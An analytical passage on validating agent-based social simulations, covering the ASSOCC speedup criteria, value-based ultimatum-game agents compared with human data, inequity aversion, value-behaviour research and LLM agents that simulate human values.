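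Jensen's new agents start with very little information, such as the time of day and what they usually do. If that is enough to settle on a single action, they take it. Otherwise they consider more, including their own needs, the rules in force and what other agents are doing. They carry out the original, full calculation only if they still can't decide. Deliberation became 16 to 17 times faster, and the gain held as the number of agents rose. Jensen found that behaviour and infection curves stayed similar to those of the original model, and he concludes that the faster version is still realistic.

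Jensen set 15 criteria to judge this. For example, at least 99% of agents should be at home at night, and at least 98% of workers should not skip work when they are able to go. At least 90% of agents who know they are ill should rest. Between 90% and 100% of those in quarantine should stay there, or between 80% and 98% during a national lockdown. Infections should also peak within a set period. He also used graphs of what agents did over time.

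Jensen fitted all the criteria to the original ASSOCC and to common-sense expectations, such as that most but not all people will obey a quarantine, rather than to data about people. He admits that some would be wrong elsewhere, since real students often go out at night. The thresholds also vary within the thesis. In the text, at least 99% of agents must have bought groceries in the past three weeks, but the threshold in the table of results is 98%. The original model scored 98.91% in a run without the virus, so it meets only the table's threshold.

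The criteria can therefore show that the fast agents are a good copy of the slow ones, but they don't test whether the slow ones resemble people. For that, Jensen relies on earlier arguments about how many aspects of life ASSOCC includes.

His result also suggests that the full calculation rarely affects what agents do. If each use takes about the same time, a sixteenfold speedup means that the new agents can use it for at most one decision in sixteen. For the rest, habit or a few pieces of information led to much the same behaviour. This is partly because agents mostly follow the timetable ASSOCC gives them, with school or work on weekday mornings and afternoons and home at night. Weighing every need at once can make a difference only in the remaining decisions, such as whether to go out during a lockdown.

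## How value-based agents compare with real people

The agents in the fishing village and ASSOCC face situations that no group of real people has faced in quite the same form, so their choices are hard to check against human ones. Experimental economists have recorded thousands of human decisions in a much simpler situation.

### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share; otherwise, neither gets anything.

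In their 2020 paper on the pandemic, Dignum and colleagues report that people offered a share of 100 dollars in the ultimatum game accept only if they get more than 30 or 40. Responders who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, because the alternative is nothing, and proposers who knew this would offer as little as possible. Dignum and colleagues base their objection to *homo economicus* on this evidence.

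To show that the amount people will give up for fairness varies, they imagine a responder who accepts 49 dollars and then refuses 45 from the same proposer because he suspects that the offers will keep shrinking. He might have taken the 45 if it had come first. This example is weaker evidence of a concern for fairness than the basic game, since a selfish responder could do the same. Giving up 45 dollars once pays off if it keeps later offers near 50. Self-interest is a much less plausible explanation for a refusal when the two players will never meet again.

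### Four kinds of agent

*The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation* (Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker, 2019) made the closest direct comparison between value-based agents and people. The co-author is Virginia Dignum, who also co-authored the COVID-19 paper, not Frank Dignum. The agents do not use the draining tanks of Frank Dignum's 2018 framework.

The human data come from five laboratory studies, with 5,950 demands and replies over a pie of 1,000. A demand is the amount the proposer wants to keep. Players stayed in one role and met a different anonymous partner each round. The first-round figures are based on only 310 observations.

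Mercuur and colleagues assume that people bring habits from similar situations in life to their first round in the laboratory. They therefore let their agents play practice rounds until the agents' behaviour settled, then compared that behaviour with what people do in the first round.

Their selfish agent is a *homo economicus* that learns from experience. It keeps a score for each of eleven possible demands (0 to 1,000 in steps of 100) and chooses each demand with probability proportional to its score. It then adds whatever it earns to the score of the demand it made. Responders use the same method to learn the highest demand they will accept.

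The norm-following agents do what they think others expect. Responders average the demands they have seen and reject any demand above that average. Proposers demand the midpoint between the lowest demand they have seen rejected and the highest they have seen accepted. The value-based agents weigh wealth against fairness. A fourth model mixes value-based and norm-following agents in one population.

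| First round | Average demand | Standard deviation of demands | Demands accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 562 | 129 | 81% |
| Value-based agents | 561 | 104 | 82% |
| Learning *homo economicus* | 551 | 59 | 60% |
| Norm-following agents | 494 | 178 | 50% |

The 95% confidence intervals for people are 547 to 576 for the demand and 76% to 85% for acceptance. Among the three unmixed models, only the value-based agents fall within both intervals. The selfish agents make realistic demands, but only because their responders reject two in five demands. The norm-following agents accept about half of demands because roughly half are above the average.

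The selfish agents also hardly learn at the setting that suits them best. Their starting scores then total only 15 points, so an agent that earns 500 in its first round has a 97% chance of repeating its demand in the next.

### How the value agent decides

Each value-based agent gives wealth an importance w and fairness an importance f. The two always add up to 2, so an agent that cares more about one cares less about the other. This simplifies Schwartz's theory, in which the corresponding values conflict but not perfectly. For an agent that receives an amount r,

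satisfaction of wealth = r/1000

satisfaction of fairness = 1 − |500 − r|/500

Wealth rises steadily with the money, while fairness peaks at an even split and falls to zero when one player gets everything.

The obvious way to combine satisfaction of wealth and satisfaction of fairness is a weighted sum, with weights w and f. When a proposer raises its demand from 500 to 1,000, satisfaction of wealth rises by 0.5 and satisfaction of fairness falls by 1, so the proposer gains only if w is more than twice f. In that case the agent demands all 1,000, and otherwise it demands 500. No demand in between is ever the best one, because both satisfactions change in a straight line.

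People's demands are spread out, so Mercuur and colleagues chose another function. Apart from a constant, which prevents division by zero, it is

utility = −w/(satisfaction of wealth) − f/(satisfaction of fairness)

The penalty for neglecting a value now grows steeply as its satisfaction approaches zero, which makes compromises attractive. An agent with w twice f demands 667. Mercuur and colleagues expected this function to give normally distributed demands, like the human ones, but fairness peaks so sharply that roughly half of the fitted proposers still demand exactly 500. A third candidate function subtracts satisfaction from importance. As printed, it makes every agent demand nothing, whatever its values.

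Responders compare the utility of their share with that of refusing. Mercuur and colleagues assume that a refusal gives no wealth but counts as fully fair, presumably because both players then get the same amount. Otherwise, an agent that valued both wealth and fairness would never refuse a positive offer. Under this assumption, an agent that weighed the two equally in the simpler weighted sum would refuse anything below 333, which is close to the threshold that Dignum and his co-authors report for people.

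The fitted model has an odder source of refusals, because under the printed formulas some agents dislike money and turn down every offer, even half the pie. The model draws the difference w − f from a normal distribution with an average of −0.55 and a standard deviation of 1.14. In about 10% of agents, the difference is below −2, which makes w negative and produces this behavior. These agents would account for more than half of the 18% of demands that the model's responders reject.

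### How much the match proves

The near-perfect figures for the value-based agents are less impressive than they look, because Mercuur and colleagues tried over 80,000 combinations of two settings, the average and the spread of w − f, and kept the one that came closest to the average human demand and acceptance rate. They had also chosen the utility function with the human demands in mind. The selfish agent, by contrast, had one setting. The economists Roth and Erev, who developed this type of agent, roughly reproduced human play in 1995 with a version that had random starting scores, but Mercuur and colleagues left that version for later work.

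Still, two adjustable numbers don't guarantee a match. Mercuur and colleagues also varied the initial demands and acceptance rates of the norm-following agents, and the acceptance rate always ended near 50% or 100%. The value-based agents also come closest to people in the spread of their demands, which is slightly better evidence because the researchers didn't fit the settings to it.

At the fitted average, fairness is about 1.8 times as important to the agents as wealth. Nobody measured whether the people in the experiments had these priorities. Mercuur and colleagues recommend checking the settings against data on people's values and interviewing players about their reasons.

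Interviews would help with another weakness. A value-based proposer demands the split that best fits its values, without accounting for the chance that the responder will refuse. Human proposers may ask for only 562 because they are fair or because they fear ending up with nothing, but the model attributes all of their restraint to fairness. A game in which the responder could not refuse would separate the two motives.

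The value-based agents' more basic problem over ten rounds is that they can't learn. People's demands rise slightly, and their acceptance rate dips and then recovers, while a value-based agent does the same thing every time. It could not behave like the responder who takes 49 dollars and later refuses 45. The norm-following agents, which now start from people's first-round behaviour, match the rise in demands well, but their acceptance rate drops to about half after the first round.

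No mixture of value-based and norm-following agents fully matched people. With about 10 norm-following agents among the 32 players, most of the averages fell within the human confidence intervals, but acceptance did not recover after round five the way it does among people. Mixtures with mostly norm-following agents came closest to people's demands, and mixtures with mostly value-based agents came closest to their replies. Mercuur and colleagues conclude that values keep behaviour stable while norms let it change. In their model this is true by construction, since they gave only the norm-following agents a memory. They advise modellers to use other agents if the details of learning matter to them.

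### Fairness as part of utility

Twenty years earlier, economists had a model of the ultimatum game that kept utility maximisation and dropped selfishness. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed in 1999 that some people dislike unequal outcomes, a preference known as inequity aversion. For two players, the utility of receiving x is

U = x − α × (how much more the other gets) − β × (how much more I get)

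Only one of the last two terms applies at a time, and α is at least as large as β, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead by the same amount. With α = 1, an offer of 30 out of 100 is worth 30 − 40 = −10 to the responder, who refuses it because refusing is worth 0. An offer of 40 is worth 40 − 20 = 20, so the responder accepts. The responder switches from refusing to accepting at an offer of 33⅓.

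This is the same threshold as for the value-based agent that weighs wealth and fairness equally in a weighted sum. The thresholds match because, when α and β both equal f/w, the two formulas differ only by a scale factor and a constant, neither of which affects the agent's choices. The value-based agent's assumption that a refusal is fully fair also has a counterpart in the other formula, which treats two players with nothing as equal. The function that Mercuur and colleagues finally chose is nonlinear, but their agent still calculates a utility for every option and takes the highest.

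"Rational choice" can mean two things. In the narrow sense, a rational agent wants as much money as possible for itself. In the broad sense, it has consistent preferences, which may include a preference for fairness, and chooses what satisfies them best. The 2019 study counts against only the narrow version, because the winning agent is rational in the broad sense. Dignum and his co-authors complain that economists have no theory of how much fairness is worth, but the study doesn't provide one either, since the value-based model gets that number by fitting it to the data.

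Mercuur and colleagues did not include inequity aversion among the rival models. Fehr and Schmidt also took on a harder task, explaining several games with one principle. People exploit their bargaining power in competitive markets but not when they bargain in pairs. Fehr and Schmidt show that the same mixture of fair and selfish people can produce both results, because the rules determine which type prevails. The value-based proposer would make the same demand in either setting, because its demand depends only on its own values. However, in later experiments inequity aversion predicted the behaviour of groups better than that of individuals, and Mercuur and colleagues tested their agents only on group averages.

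### How well values predict behaviour

Schwartz's values would explain more than a fitted preference for fairness if they linked a person's choices in the ultimatum game to their choices elsewhere. Someone who scored high on universalism in a questionnaire should then demand less in the game, donate more and perhaps take fewer fish.

Mercuur and colleagues describe the connection between values and actions as weak but general. They cite Gifford (2014), whose review of environmental psychology found a consistent correlation that was too weak to predict actions without other variables. They also cite Miles (2015), who used the European Social Survey to relate values to 15 kinds of behaviour, including prayer, voting and housework. He found links in all 25 countries. On average, values had a statistically detectable relation to 59% of the behaviours in a country, from 27% in Hungary to 87% in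 Germany, though most of the relations were small.

Miles also ran an experiment similar to the ultimatum game, except that the recipient could not refuse. He gave each of 907 people ten raffle tickets and let them pass some on to a stranger who had none. People who rated universalism and benevolence highly relative to power and achievement were more likely to give away exactly half. Miles measured values before he observed the choice, whereas the 2019 study inferred them from the same choices it was meant to explain.

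Some values predict behaviour much better than others. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found that stimulation and tradition relate strongly to the behaviour that expresses them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction relate to it moderately, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. This supports the choice of values in the fishing village (tradition, power, universalism and self-direction) better than that in ASSOCC, where security and conformity lie behind several of the needs. Miles's results are another reason for caution about ASSOCC, because values predicted slightly more kinds of behaviour in countries with more personal freedom and so may predict less during a lockdown.

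Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, also found that a value is more closely related to everyday behaviour among people who consider it important than among those who don't. A simulated villager devoted to tradition may therefore resemble a real person more closely than one who holds no value strongly. Nearly all of this evidence concerns what people say they do in daily life, so it offers little guidance on the large decisions in which Dignum expects values to matter most openly.

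### Language models as people with values

Some researchers now ask a language model to play a person with certain values instead of writing a decision formula. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, told seven models to imagine being someone who greatly valued power, tradition or another of Schwartz's ten values, and then gave them psychological questionnaires. The answers reproduced Schwartz's circle. In the best model, the links between values and reported behaviour had an average correlation of 0.68 with the links found in people. Results are less reassuring when agents are compared with records of what people did. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, used 1.1 million reviews, online comments and visits to places for this comparison. The more they prompted agents to reason about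 psychology, the more extreme and alike the agents became, until the variance of their values was 41% below the human level. The difference shrank to about 1% when a separate model, trained on human behaviour, selected the actions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, strengthened or removed single values in communities of 25 agents and found that a community without benevolence quickly collapsed, but this does not show whether people would do the same. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) used agents with profiles from the World Values Survey instead of assigned Schwartz values. In the ultimatum game, these agents offered 41 out of 100 on average, close to the 44 that people offer in the data of Mercuur and colleagues. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that even convincing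 agents do not validate a simulated society, because the results also depend on its institutions, who receives which information and the order in which agents act. The same applies to agents built from formulas, as van den Hurk's settings for offices and homes illustrate.
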